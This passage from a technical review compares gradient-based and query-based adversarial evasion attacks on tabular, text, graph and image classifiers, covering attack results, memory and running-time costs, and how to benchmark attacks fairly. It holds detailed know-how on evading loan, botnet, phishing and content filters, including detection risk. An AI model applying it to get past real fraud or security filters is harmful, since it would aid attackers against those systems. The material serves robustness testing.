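| URL | VIME | 92.5 | 56.3 | 56.5 | 49.5 | 92.2 |
| URL | STG | 93.3 | 72.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 | 93.2 |
| URL | TabNet | 93.4 | 19.3 | 17.5 | 11.0 | 90.9 |
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 61.1 |
| LCLD | RLN | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 38.9 |
| LCLD | VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 | 52.6 |
| LCLD | STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 53.0 |
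| LCLD | TabNet | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 49.0 |
| CTU | TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| CTU | RLN | 97.8 | 97.8 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 97.5 |
| CTU | VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 95.1 |
| CTU | STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| CTU | TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 |
| WiDS | TabTransformer | 75.5 | 48.0 | 59.2 | 45.9 | 67.7 |
| WiDS | RLN | 77.5 | 61.8 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 77.0 |
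| WiDS | VIME | 72.3 | 51.4 | 59.4 | 50.3 | 71.2 |
| WiDS | STG | 77.6 | 65.1 | 68.8 | 63.8 | 77.5 |
| WiDS | TabNet | 79.7 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 73.1 |

Neither CAPGD nor MOEVA was better overall. CAPGD reduced accuracy more in ten cases, MOEVA did in eight, and they tied in two. On the patient data, CAPGD was stronger against all five models. On the botnet data, it never succeeded, while MOEVA reduced TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to zero. The botnet dataset has 360 rules, all linear according to the 2024 study, though the 2021 study counted 34 as non-linear. Simonetto and colleagues suggested in 2021 that the penalties for so many rules pull the gradient in conflicting directions, which would explain why a gradient-based attack fails there and a population search doesn't.

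CAPGD and MOEVA succeeded on mostly the same inputs. Over all models and datasets, CAPGD found evasions for 477 inputs that MOEVA missed, about 7% of CAPGD's total, and MOEVA found evasions for 953 that CAPGD missed. Much of MOEVA's advantage probably comes from two models, TabNet and VIME, on the botnet dataset. The test set there contains about 400 malicious records, so if the study used all of them, these two models account for roughly 600 of the 953.

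BF* solved only five inputs that neither CAPGD nor MOEVA solved. It had a limit of 100 iterations and divided each numerical feature into 150 ranges, so these results reflect a short search on a coarse grid. On loans, it reduced STG's robust accuracy to 53.0%, slightly lower than the 53.6% under CAA.

CAPGD took about 1 to 9 seconds per experiment, and MOEVA took 48 to 165. CAA's running time depended on how many inputs CAPGD had already solved. For RLN on loans, CAA took 10 seconds and MOEVA alone took 50. On the botnet data, CAPGD solved no inputs, so CAA took 8% to 16% longer than MOEVA. BF* took between 12 seconds and almost three hours.

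A longer search changed some results completely. The next table gives CAA's robust accuracy on the botnet data for different numbers of MOEVA generations.

| Model | 50 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 95.8% | 94.0% | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 76.0% | 40.8% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| TabNet | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

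RLN looks almost as robust as STG when the search runs for the standard 100 generations (10,000 queries per input), but it has no robustness when the search runs for 1,000 generations (100,000 queries). On loans, the longer search made almost no difference. Raising CAPGD's iterations from 10 to 100 lowered accuracy under CAA by less than 4 percentage points in every case.

CAA can also miss evasions. When Simonetto and colleagues raised the distance budget from 1 to 5 on the loan data, STG's robust accuracy rose from 38.5% to 48.9%. Every input within a distance of 1 is also within a distance of 5, so a perfect attack could not have done worse with the larger budget. The standard budget is 0.5, which may be too small to allow any category swaps.

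The study also attacked models trained on PGD examples. On the loan data, this training raised RLN's robust accuracy from zero to 63.0%, but VIME's only to 10.4%. On the botnet data, the PGD-trained RLN kept 97.1% accuracy. That isn't strong evidence that the defence worked, because the undefended RLN still had 94.0% accuracy after 100 generations.

MOEVA uses the model's scores to compare candidates, not to estimate a gradient. The comparison with CAPGD is therefore between a search attack and a gradient-based one, and it doesn't test ZOO. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, mentions ZOO as an early query-based attack, but MOEVA is the only attack of that kind it uses.

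### Attacks on tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model learns from a very large number of mostly synthetic tables. It can then make a prediction for a new row from a set of labelled rows, called the context, without further training. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto et al., 2025) applied CAPGD and CAA to two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. The attacks could use the model's weights and its context but changed only the new row. The botnet data had too many features for these models, so the tests covered the other three datasets.

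Each cell in the table gives accuracy without an attack, after CAPGD and after CAA. CAPGD can't attack tree models, so CAA is equivalent to MOEVA on them.

| Model | Loans | Phishing | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 / 22.4 / 9.0 | 97.1 / 47.6 / 25.2 | 70.7 / 49.2 / 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 / 18.5 / 10.2 | 96.7 / 82.9 / 20.2 | 75.5 / 38.2 / 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 / – / 10.3 | 97.4 / – / 16.3 | 80.4 / – / 35.7 |
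| Random forest | 64.6 / – / 27.5 | 95.9 / – / 48.3 | 49.3 / – / 11.0 |
| STG | 66.0 / 56.1 / 52.6 | 93.3 / 71.5 / 56.9 | 77.6 / 64.2 / 63.6 |

The search stage mattered more for the foundation models than for most ordinary neural networks. After CAPGD alone, TabICL appeared to be the most robust of the seven neural models on the phishing data, with 82.9% accuracy. Adding MOEVA lowered its accuracy to 20.2%, fifth among the nine models in the study. This large gap suggests that gradients through TabICL are a poor guide to valid evasions, though Djilani and colleagues don't isolate the cause. The search budget also affected the result, as it did for the earlier models. Raising MOEVA's generations from 50 to 200 more than halved both foundation models' accuracy on the phishing data but hardly changed it on loans.

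An attacker may not need access to the foundation model. Evasions computed against VIME reduced accuracy on loans to 9.9% for TabPFNv2 and 8.8% for TabICL, about as low as the direct attacks. But transfer depended heavily on the pair of models, and on the phishing data, evasions computed against VIME left TabPFNv2 at 90.0% accuracy. Djilani and colleagues tried a defence that replaces rows of the context with attacked versions without changing the weights. In one case on loans, it raised robust accuracy from 9.9% to 41.2%.

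*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 classification datasets under eight disturbances. TabPFN had the higher mean score under all eight, although one of the differences could be due to chance. The disturbances included poisoned data and transformed features, so the results don't show how either model would withstand a search for evasions. In the tests by Djilani and colleagues, XGBoost was more robust than TabPFNv2 on the patient data and less robust on the phishing data.

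*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests evasion attacks on TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost using two network traffic datasets. It runs constrained PGD on a substitute model, transfers the resulting inputs to the targets, and compares them with random noise of the same size. If the noise causes as many errors as PGD, the model is sensitive to small changes and the gradients did not help. The random baselines of Berger and colleagues serve the same purpose for text, but the CAA study has no such control.

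## Memory and running time

Every attack needs enough memory for the model's weights. A gradient-based attack must also store the intermediate values of the forward pass for the backward pass, while a zeroth-order attack can discard them layer by layer.

The peak memory is therefore roughly

- P + B(LS + W) for a gradient-based attack;
- P + BW for a zeroth-order attack.

P is the memory for the weights, B is the number of inputs the model processes at once, and L is the number of layers. S is the memory each layer needs per input to store values for the backward pass, and W is the most temporary memory any layer needs per input. The formulas leave out the attack's own data, which is large for some of the attacks below.

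These differences hardly matter for a small tabular model such as the Lending Club network. A gradient-based attack on 10,000 applications at once would store only 4.5 MB of hidden values.

### A worked example

The example here is a text classifier about the size of BERT. It is a transformer, a network in which each layer compares every token with every other token. It has 12 layers, each making 12 sets of these comparisons, and represents each token by 768 numbers. The vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, and each text is 512 tokens long. The model's weights, about 108 million in all, take up 0.43 GB at four bytes each.

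To compute the gradient with respect to the input, each layer stores 9 × 768 numbers plus 12 × 512 comparison weights per token, or 13,056 numbers in total. S is therefore 26.7 MB per text, and all 12 layers store 321 MB. If a layer temporarily holds at most 15,360 numbers per token, W is 31.5 MB.

| Method | One text at a time | 32 texts at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroth-order attack | 0.46 GB | 1.44 GB |
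| Gradient-based attack | 0.79 GB | 11.71 GB |
| Gradient-based attack with checkpointing | 0.51 GB | 2.90 GB |
| Fine-tuning all weights with Adam | 2.22 GB | 17.24 GB |

The zeroth-order attack needs 41% less memory than the gradient-based attack without checkpointing when processing one text at a time, and 88% less when processing 32. The saving grows because the weights take up the same space however many texts the model processes at once. A tester who runs out of memory can reduce the number of texts processed at once. This requires no extra passes per text, but graphics processors (GPUs) work less efficiently on small batches.

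Checkpointing saves memory by recomputing values instead of storing them. In this example, the forward pass stores only the input to each layer, and the software reruns each layer when the backward pass reaches it to recover the other values. This reduces the stored values from 321 MB to 46 MB per text but adds about one forward pass. A backward pass to the input takes roughly as long as a forward pass, so each gradient takes about 50% longer. A gradient-based attack could process two texts without checkpointing, or 13 with it, in the 1.44 GB that the zeroth-order attack needs for 32 texts.

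Most zeroth-order attacks save time by evaluating many candidates for the same text at once, but each candidate takes up as much memory as a separate text. On this model, evaluating 12 or more candidates at a time uses more memory than computing one gradient for that text. Evaluating them one after another avoids this but takes longer. Measuring every possible single-token swap in one text would take 15.6 million queries.

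A gradient-based ranking of those swaps has 512 × 30,522 entries, one for each token at each position, and would take up 62.5 MB. The attack can compute the ranking one position at a time after the backward pass has released the stored values, so the ranking doesn't have to raise peak memory use.

The memory advantage of a zeroth-order attack on a single text is usually smaller for wider models. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights but only about doubles the number of stored values per token, so the weights take up a larger share of the memory.

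### Why training saves more memory than an attack

The best-known memory savings from zeroth-order methods come from training. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of an existing model for a new task. With Adam, it needs a gradient and two running averages for every weight. Together with the weights, these take up 1.73 GB in the example. Computing the weight gradients also requires storing more values from the forward pass, 453 MB per text instead of 321 MB. An input attack needs gradients and averages only for the input, which is far smaller than the model.

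*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduced MeZO, a zeroth-order training method. MeZO shifts all the weights both ways along a random direction, measures the loss each time, and uses the difference to set how far to move along that direction. Storing the direction would double the memory for the weights, so MeZO stores only the random seed and regenerates the direction from it when needed.

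Fine-tuning OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion weights, took 12 times as much memory with Adam as with MeZO. Prefix tuning, which trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged, took six times as much as MeZO. Prefix tuning is the closer comparison for a gradient-based input attack, because both run a backward pass through the model without needing gradients for all the weights. Judging by the two ratios, about half the memory for ordinary fine-tuning probably went to training the full set of weights.

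They also measured RoBERTa-large, a model with 350 million weights. A batch of 16 texts needed 327.5 MB beyond the weights for a forward pass and 24,156 MB for backpropagation, a ratio of 74 to 1. The ratio for total memory is smaller. If the weights take up 1.4 GB, at four bytes each, the totals are 1.7 GB and 25.6 GB, or about 15 to 1. Gradients for the weights would account for only 1.4 GB of the backpropagation figure, so stored values probably make up most of it. An input attack would also need many of these values, but not all.

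The memory comparisons for the OPT models included neither checkpointing, which Malladi and colleagues discuss only in theory, nor FlashAttention. If a network produces N values, checkpointing can reduce the number stored to about √N for roughly twice the computation. FlashAttention recomputes the attention weights between tokens instead of storing them. In the worked example, it would reduce the stored values from 321 MB to about 190 MB per text.

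Malladi and colleagues also tested forward-mode differentiation, which calculates the slope along one direction during a single forward pass. It needed 831 MB beyond the weights of RoBERTa-large, far less than backpropagation. However, it has little use in an attack on discrete inputs, because it would return the same linear prediction for a given swap as the gradient, while an ordinary query measures the swap's actual effect with less memory.

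MeZO saved memory but took many more steps than Adam, 20,000 compared with 625 on the OPT models. On a model with 30 billion weights, each MeZO step was 7.74 times as fast and used an eighth as many GPUs. By these figures, MeZO took about four times as long overall but used about half as many GPU-hours. Malladi and colleagues stress that the time saving depends on the implementation.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* explains why MeZO works with billions of weights by assuming that the loss curves strongly in only a few directions, which it attributes to the model's earlier training. In the paper's tests, MeZO also needed a prompt that made the new task resemble that training. Without one, its accuracy on film reviews fell from 89.6% to 51.9%, about the same as guessing. The explanation is about how the loss changes with the weights, so it gives no reason to expect equally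 fast convergence when an attack changes the input.

Newer zeroth-order training methods have narrowed the gap in accuracy but remain slow. *Powering Up Zeroth-Order Training via Subspace Gradient Orthogonalization* (Lang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced ZO-Muon. It estimates the gradient within a small random subspace of the weights, which reduces noise, and then gives the main directions of the estimate equal strength. The table shows the paper's results for fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, on film reviews. LoRA is a gradient-based method that trains a small number of added weights.

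| Method | Memory | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 4 × 32.8 GB | 22 min | 96.0% |
| LoRA | 2 × 27.9 GB | 14 min | 95.0% |
| MeZO | 21.0 GB | 4 h 52 min | 92.7% |
| ZO-Muon | 19.4 GB | 3 h 57 min | 94.3% |

ZO-Muon used about a seventh of the total memory of full fine-tuning but 2.7 times as many GPU-hours. It used about a third of the memory of LoRA but 8.5 times as many GPU-hours. Zeroth-order training can lose its memory advantage if it stores extra information. In the same test, HiZOO, which uses estimates of the loss's curvature, needed 39.3 GB, about twice as much as ZO-Muon.

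### When the gradient itself is too large

In the examples so far, the gradient with respect to the input has been small compared with the stored values, but in attacks on graphs it is not. A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph using their features and their links, or edges, to other nodes. In a citation network, for example, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. An attacker can add or remove edges, so every pair of nodes is a yes-or-no feature.

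A graph with n nodes has n² entries in its table of possible edges. Software can save memory by storing only the edges that exist, which are usually a tiny fraction of these. But the gradient also has a value for every missing edge, because the attacker could add that edge. For a graph with 169,343 nodes, such as the citation network ogbn-arxiv, the gradient has 28.7 billion entries and takes up 115 GB in 32-bit numbers. If edges have no direction, the attack needs only half the table, which still takes up 57 GB, not counting anything else the attack stores.

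Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, avoid this by computing the gradient for only a small random block of possible edges at a time. Their attack, PR-BCD (projected randomised block coordinate descent), works as follows:

1. Draw b possible edges at random and give each a probability of being flipped, meaning added if it is missing or removed if it exists. All the probabilities start at zero.
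2. Run the model with these probabilities as fractional changes to the edges, and compute the gradient for the b entries only.
3. Take a gradient step, then adjust the probabilities so that they stay between 0 and 1 and their sum doesn't exceed the number of allowed changes.
4. Keep the most promising entries, replace the others with new random ones, and return to step 2.
5. At the end, draw several sets of whole edge changes from the probabilities and keep the set that does the most damage.

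*Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) calls step 4 survival of the fittest. PR-BCD still attacks a continuous relaxation with gradients, but the memory needed for the gradient depends on b instead of n². For a block of 3 million edges, the gradient takes 12 MB. Geisler and colleagues also propose a greedy version, which flips the edges with the largest gradients in each block. It ranks edges much as HotFlip ranks swaps, but only within a random subset.

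The drawback is that the attack never tests most of the possible edges. Even if each of 500 steps used a completely new block of 3 million node pairs, the attack would cover only about a tenth of the 14.3 billion pairs in ogbn-arxiv. Geisler and colleagues argue that an effective attack doesn't have to test every edge, and they found that block size mattered more on larger graphs.

GPU memory also limits the size of the block. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) found that 10 million edges was about the most that would fit on one GPU for ogbn-arxiv. The gradient for that block takes up only 40 MB. Most of the memory probably goes to values the model computes for each candidate edge. Storing 64 numbers for each of the 10 million edges takes 2.6 GB, and the backward pass may need several such sets.

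### A direct comparison on graphs

The same study compares the running time and memory use of a gradient-based attack and a zeroth-order attack on one discrete task. The zeroth-order attack, EvA, is a genetic search that needs only the model's predictions. Each candidate is a list of edges to flip, so the size of the graph hardly affects the memory needed to store the candidates. A population of 1,024 candidates with 100 edges each takes up less than 1 MB if each edge is an eight-byte number. Evaluating the candidates takes much more memory. EvA can combine many altered graphs into one large graph and run the model on all of them in a single forward pass, which saves time but uses more memory.

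Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran EvA and PR-BCD on Pubmed, a citation network of 19,717 papers, with different amounts of time and memory. They present the results in graphs, without exact figures. In runs of less than a minute, the two attacks performed similarly. EvA improved with more time or memory, while PR-BCD hardly changed.

With a budget of 10% of the edges connected to the attacked papers, EvA lowered one model's accuracy on Pubmed to 42.93%, and PR-BCD lowered it to 55.54%. EvA's standard settings of 1,024 candidates and 500 generations require about 512,000 evaluations of altered graphs, while PR-BCD takes 600 gradient steps. A tester with the model in house may be able to run that many evaluations, but an outsider who has to query a service probably can't. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

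EvA's better results come largely from its objective. On CoraML, a smaller citation network, with a budget of 5%, a basic version of the genetic search that used a standard training loss left accuracy at 78.86%, while PR-BCD reduced it to 66.48%. Changing the genetic search to minimise accuracy directly reduced accuracy to 54.02%, and a better choice of random changes reduced it further to 52.95%. PR-BCD can't minimise accuracy directly because accuracy has no useful derivative. Removing gradients therefore helped by allowing the attack to use a better objective.

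The comparison also depends on how many edges the attacker may change. When the attacker wanted the model to misclassify a single paper, PR-BCD did better than EvA with one change but worse with two or more. With up to ten changes, PR-BCD failed on 16 papers in CoraML and EvA on two. Akhondzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the combined effects of several changes, which the gradient at the starting point can't capture.

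This study measured both attack families on the same discrete task, but its results don't show how much memory gradient estimation would use, because EvA is a search attack. Akhondzadeh and colleagues note that an earlier graph attack that estimates gradients from small changes doesn't scale well even to graphs with a few thousand nodes. The comparison of CAPGD and MOEVA on tabular data covers running time but not memory.

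### Memory and time outside the model

The attack's own calculations can matter more than the passes through the model. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, compared gradient-based attacks that try to change as few input values as possible. Their own attack, σ-zero, replaces the number of changed values with a smooth approximation, the sum of

δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ),

where δᵢ is the change to value i and σ is 0.001. A change of 0.1 counts as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. This sum has a useful gradient, unlike the actual count, and σ-zero also resets very small changes to zero after each step.

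The table gives results for ResNet-18, an image classifier, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs in batches of 16. A forward pass and a backward pass each count as one pass.

| Attack | Peak memory | Seconds per image | Passes | Success with at most 24 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.46 GB | 4.13 | 2,690 | 35.4% |
| FMN | 0.66 GB | 0.73 | 2,000 | 62.6% |
| BBadv | 0.72 GB | 231.67 | 2,010 | 77.5% |
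| σ-zero | 0.84 GB | 1.18 | 2,000 | 82.6% |
| VFGA | over 40 GB | 1.22 | 1,080 | 57.9% |

All five attacks use gradients from the same model, but their memory use ranges from under 1 GB to more than the test GPU's 40 GB. The number of passes alone is not enough to judge an attack's memory use or running time. VFGA made the fewest passes but used the most memory, because it explores many combinations of changes. Cinà and colleagues had to rerun it with smaller batches, which increased its running time. BBadv made almost the same number of passes as σ-zero but took 196 times as long, so most of its time must have gone to its own optimisation steps.

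Sparse-RS, a zeroth-order attack that searches at random, was also timed, but its memory use was not reported. With up to 100 changes on ResNet-18, it succeeded on 89.3% of images and took 0.32 seconds per image, while σ-zero succeeded on 99.7% and took 0.06 seconds. Sparse-RS averaged 390 forward passes, and σ-zero averaged 190 forward and backward passes combined. Sparse-RS therefore took longer per pass, although it never ran a backward pass. This may reflect the implementation. All these attacks could change pixels by any amount, so the figures don't show how they would perform on categorical inputs.

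Zeroth-order attacks can also need a lot of memory for their own calculations. Cai and colleagues set out to improve methods that recover a sparse gradient from random measurements. Those methods need memory that grows at least in proportion to s·d·log d, where d is the number of inputs and s is the number of non-zero entries in the gradient. Their own method, ZO-BCD, divides the inputs into J random blocks and estimates the gradient for one block at a time, which reduces the memory to about s·d/J², apart from logarithmic factors. A second version generates every random direction by shifting the entries of a single one, which makes the memory proportional to d/J.

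These savings are large if d is large. Suppose an attack is on 1.7 million inputs, 10,000 of which have non-zero slopes, and stores one byte for each entry of its random directions. With a constant of 1 in the formula for the number of measurements, the directions would take up about 244 GB without blocks. With 100 blocks, they would take up 18 MB, or 17 kB in the version with shifted directions. The attack would still have to store the model and the input itself.

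Cai and colleagues used ZO-BCD to attack an audio classifier through more than 1.7 million wavelet coefficients, which describe a sound as a sum of short patterns. The attack made the classifier choose a specific wrong class in 97.9% of cases. Unlike edges or categories, these coefficients can change by the tiny amounts that ZO-BCD's difference steps require.

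## How to compare the two kinds of attack fairly

Published success rates for gradient-based and zeroth-order attacks are often not comparable, because the tests differ in more than which attack they use. A fair comparison keeps six things the same.

| Same for both attacks | Error this prevents |
|---|---|
| Model | A difference between two models looks like a difference between two attacks |
| Starting inputs | One attack gets easier inputs, or credit for inputs that the model already misclassified |
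| Allowed set | One attack wins by changing something that the other may not change |
| Decision threshold | An attack stops at a score that the real system would still reject |
| Tuning effort | A carefully tuned attack beats a rival that runs on poor default settings |
| Several random seeds | One lucky run decides the result |

Some results in earlier sections don't meet these conditions. Alhussien and colleagues ran ZOO on a decision tree but the white-box attacks on a neural network. Cartella and colleagues had no successful attacks until they replaced the software's threshold with the model's.

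The attacks should start from inputs that the model classifies correctly. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark for neural networks on tabular data, also restricts them to the class an attacker would want to escape, such as rejected loans or botnet traffic. Using the same inputs for both attacks makes it easier to judge whether a difference is due to chance. Suppose that, out of 100 inputs, attack A succeeds on 12 where B fails, and B succeeds on 5 where A fails. If the attacks were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in seven, so A's lead of seven percentage points is weak evidence that A is better.

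The allowed set depends partly on how precise the inputs can be. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, attacked a commercial image filter that accepted only whole-number pixel values. The smallest possible step was about four times as coarse as the precision their attack normally used. The filter was much harder to evade than their other targets, and they think this restriction was probably the reason.

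Apart from gradients, the attacks should also have the same information. In *SoK*, a review of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) give an example in which unequal information changed which attack looked better. ODS-RGF, which uses four substitute models, needed an average of 1,242 queries, while the Square Attack, a random search without substitutes, needed 2,317. Suya and colleagues then gave the Square Attack the same substitutes. They first tried images that fooled the substitutes and ran the search only when those images failed to fool the target, which reduced the average to 117 queries.

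Default settings can also determine the outcome of a comparison. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on image classifiers. It scored each attack on a scale where 100% means matching, on every image, the best result that any attack found. In one test, the original code for an adaptive version of PGD scored 90.9%, while another library's version of the same attack scored 26%. The second version made five random starts by default instead of one and used up its budget on them. A fairer procedure is to let each attack try the same number of settings on a separate set of inputs, then fix the settings before the test. The settings would include the step size and number of starts for PGD, and the size of the difference step for ZOO.

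The results of any attack with random starts, directions or mutations depend on the random seed. If an attack succeeds in 30% of its runs on a given input, at least one of five runs will succeed 83% of the time. Reporting the best of five is fair only if the budget includes all five runs. Otherwise, the tester should report the average over seeds and how much the results vary.

### Why invalid outputs count as failures

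In the following invented example, two attacks each try to change 100 applications that the model classified correctly.

| Result | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the model | 90 | 45 |
| Fools the model with a valid input | 30 | 40 |
| Success rate, ignoring validity | 90% | 45% |
| Success rate after discarding invalid outputs | 75% | 42% |
| Valid success rate | 30% | 40% |

A fools the model twice as often as B, but nobody could submit 60 of its 90 results. B is the stronger attack.

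Discarding the invalid outputs still puts A ahead. Suppose that every failed attempt returns the original, valid application. Discarding then removes 60 of A's applications from the count and leaves 30 successes out of 40, while B has 40 out of 95. A's success rate is higher because applications where its output was invalid, and it found no valid evasion, no longer count against it. Counting invalid outputs as failures, as Simonetto and colleagues do in TabularBench, keeps all 100 applications in the denominator.

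The tester should apply the same repair step to both attacks' outputs before comparing them. If repair made 20 of A's 60 invalid results valid without losing the misclassification, A's success rate would reach 50%, but B's results might improve too. To measure how vulnerable the model is, rather than which attack is better, the tester should count the applications on which at least one attack succeeds. In the table, that count is between 40 and 70, depending on how much the successes overlap.

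Checking whether adversarial inputs are valid also changes which models look robust. For models with ordinary training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relationship between robustness to attacks that ignore the input constraints and robustness to attacks that satisfy them. A bank that chose such a model by testing it only with attacks that ignore the constraints would therefore learn little about its robustness to valid attacks.

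Robust accuracy can mislead as a measure of vulnerability even when all the counted evasions are valid. In TabularBench, training the STG network on attacked loan applications lowered its robust accuracy from 53.6% to 12.1%, mostly because its accuracy without an attack fell from 66.4% to 15.6%. The valid success rate rose only from 19% to 22%.

A validity check can only enforce explicit rules, and some relationships are too loose to write down as rules. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, give the example of an employee's performance rating, which depends partly on client feedback. They therefore also measure how unusual each attacked input is among ordinary inputs of the class the model assigns it. For example, an income that is common among rejected applicants may be unusual among accepted ones.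 It seems better to report this measure separately from validity, because real applicants can be unusual too.

### Converting gradient steps and queries

A query takes one forward pass, while a gradient step takes a forward and a backward pass. A common rule of thumb counts a backward pass as two forward passes. This is because the backward pass does two multiplications per layer, each about as large as the one in the forward pass. One gives the slopes for the layer's inputs and the other gives the slopes for its weights. By this rule,

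- 100 gradient steps take 100 × (1 + 2) = 300 forward-pass equivalents;
- 10,000 queries take 10,000 forward-pass equivalents.

The zeroth-order attack therefore uses 33 times as much computation. For the same amount, the gradient-based attack could take 3,333 steps.

If the software skips the weight gradients, which an input attack doesn't need, the 100 steps take only about 200 forward-pass equivalents, and the ratio rises to 50. AttackBench also counts a backward pass as one pass, so its limit of 2,000 passes allows about 1,000 gradient steps. A tester can time both passes on the actual model instead of relying on either rule.

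Published tests can give the two kinds of attack very unequal budgets. In the 2024 comparison on tabular data, CAPGD made two runs of ten steps per input, or about 60 forward-pass equivalents by the same conversion, while MOEVA made 10,000 queries. Giving CAPGD more steps would probably not have changed the results much, since raising its iterations tenfold hardly improved the combined attack, CAA.

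Two attacks that use the same amount of computation can take different amounts of time. Gradient steps must run one after another, because each starts where the last ended, while a zeroth-order attack can run many queries through the model at once. MOEVA's 10,000 queries form 100 rounds of 100, so with suitable hardware it may take far less than 33 times as long as 100 gradient steps.

The right unit depends on who is attacking and what limits them:

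- **Queries** suit an outsider, but they are a poor unit for comparing an outsider with a white-box tester, because gradient steps on one's own copy of a model use no queries to the target.
- **Time** suits a tester who has the model in house and, as Itzhakev and colleagues point out, can query it without limit.
- **Money** makes it possible to add up different resources. At invented prices of $1 per 1,000 queries and $2 per hour for a graphics processor, attacking 500 applications with 10,000 queries each costs $5,000, while ten hours of gradient computation costs $20.
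- **Detection risk** matters most if the system monitors its users, because one suspicious query may then cost more than thousands of harmless ones.

Two attacks can swap rank when they are compared by running time instead of by iterations or queries. Suya and colleagues compared two transfer attacks based on repeated FGSM steps. SMI-FGSM did slightly better than MIDI-FGSM after 100 iterations, but MIDI-FGSM was almost twice as fast and did better when both ran for 30 minutes per batch. They also compared two label-only attacks, BayesOpt and RayS. BayesOpt, which fits a statistical model to decide where to query next, succeeded more often when both had few queries. RayS succeeded much more often for the same running time, because BayesOpt's own calculations take so long.

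To get reliable timings, Suya and colleagues ran one attack at a time on the same machine. They recommend running each attack until its success rate levels off, and cite 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues that also advise running attacks until they converge. Stopping at an arbitrary limit can hide most of an attack's strength. One transfer attack's success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80% when it ran longer than the usual 40 iterations.

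### Success at each budget

Averaging queries over successful attacks only, as in the SignHunter comparison, makes an attack that stops early look more efficient than it is. In the next invented example, C and D are the same attack, but C stops after 100 queries per input and D after 10,000. Each tries 100 inputs. Both solve 20 easy ones in an average of 50 queries, and D also solves 60 harder ones in an average of 2,000.

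| Measure | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Average queries over successes | 50 | 1,513 |
| All queries divided by successes | 450 | 4,013 |
| Success within 100 queries | 20% | 20% |
| Success within 10,000 queries | 20% | 80% |

C looks 30 times as efficient as D by the first measure. Including the queries spent on failures reduces this to nine times but doesn't solve the problem, because any single average depends on both how fast an attack solves an input and which inputs it solves.

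A success-against-budget curve avoids this. For each input, the tester records how much of the budget the attack had used when it first found a valid evasion. The height of the curve at a budget b is the share of all inputs for which that amount is b or less. Inputs that the attack never solved still count in the denominator. C and D have the same curve up to 100 queries, after which C's is flat and D's keeps rising.

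The two attacks' success curves may also cross. A gradient-based attack might solve a third of the inputs almost at once and then stop improving, while a search starts slowly but eventually solves more. Which attack is better then depends on the budget, and a single number would not show this.

One long run per input is enough to draw the whole curve if the attack behaves the same way whatever its limit. CAPGD needs a separate run for each budget because the planned number of iterations determines when its steps shrink, so the first ten steps of a run of 100 are different from a run of ten. The same applies to σ-zero, whose step-size schedule also depends on the planned length of the run.

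The size of the allowed change is a second budget, and attack success should be plotted against it separately. In TabularBench, a TabNet network trained on attacked phishing data kept 91.8% accuracy at the standard L2 limit of 0.5. At a limit of 5, its accuracy fell to zero, while a version trained with additional synthetic data stayed above 40%. For categorical data, the horizontal axis could show the number of changed features or the cost to the attacker, and the curve would rise in steps.

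Cinà and colleagues turn such a curve into the score used in AttackBench. They plot accuracy against the size of the change and calculate

optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

The score compares each attack with an imaginary best attack, which uses the smallest successful change that any tested attack found for each image. Each attack has a curve of the model's accuracy against the size of the change allowed. The score is (ρε₀ − A)/(ρε₀ − A*), where ρ is the model's accuracy without an attack, A is the area under the attack's curve, A* is the area under the best attack's curve, and ε₀ is the distance at which the best attack's curve reaches zero. With ρ = 0.9, ε₀ = 10, A = 4.2 and A* = 3, the score is 4.8/6, or 80%. The scores are then averaged over several models, so that an attack can't rank first by working well on only one of them.

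An attack that scores 100% may still miss the smallest possible changes, because A* depends on which attacks were compared. No attack averaged 100%. Cinà and colleagues conclude that combining attacks can give better estimates of robustness.

### When some queries cost more than others

A filter for malware, fraud or banned images reacts differently to harmless and suspicious inputs. Debenedetti and colleagues call a query flagged if the model assigns it to the class that the attacker wants to escape. They calculate the total cost as

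cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

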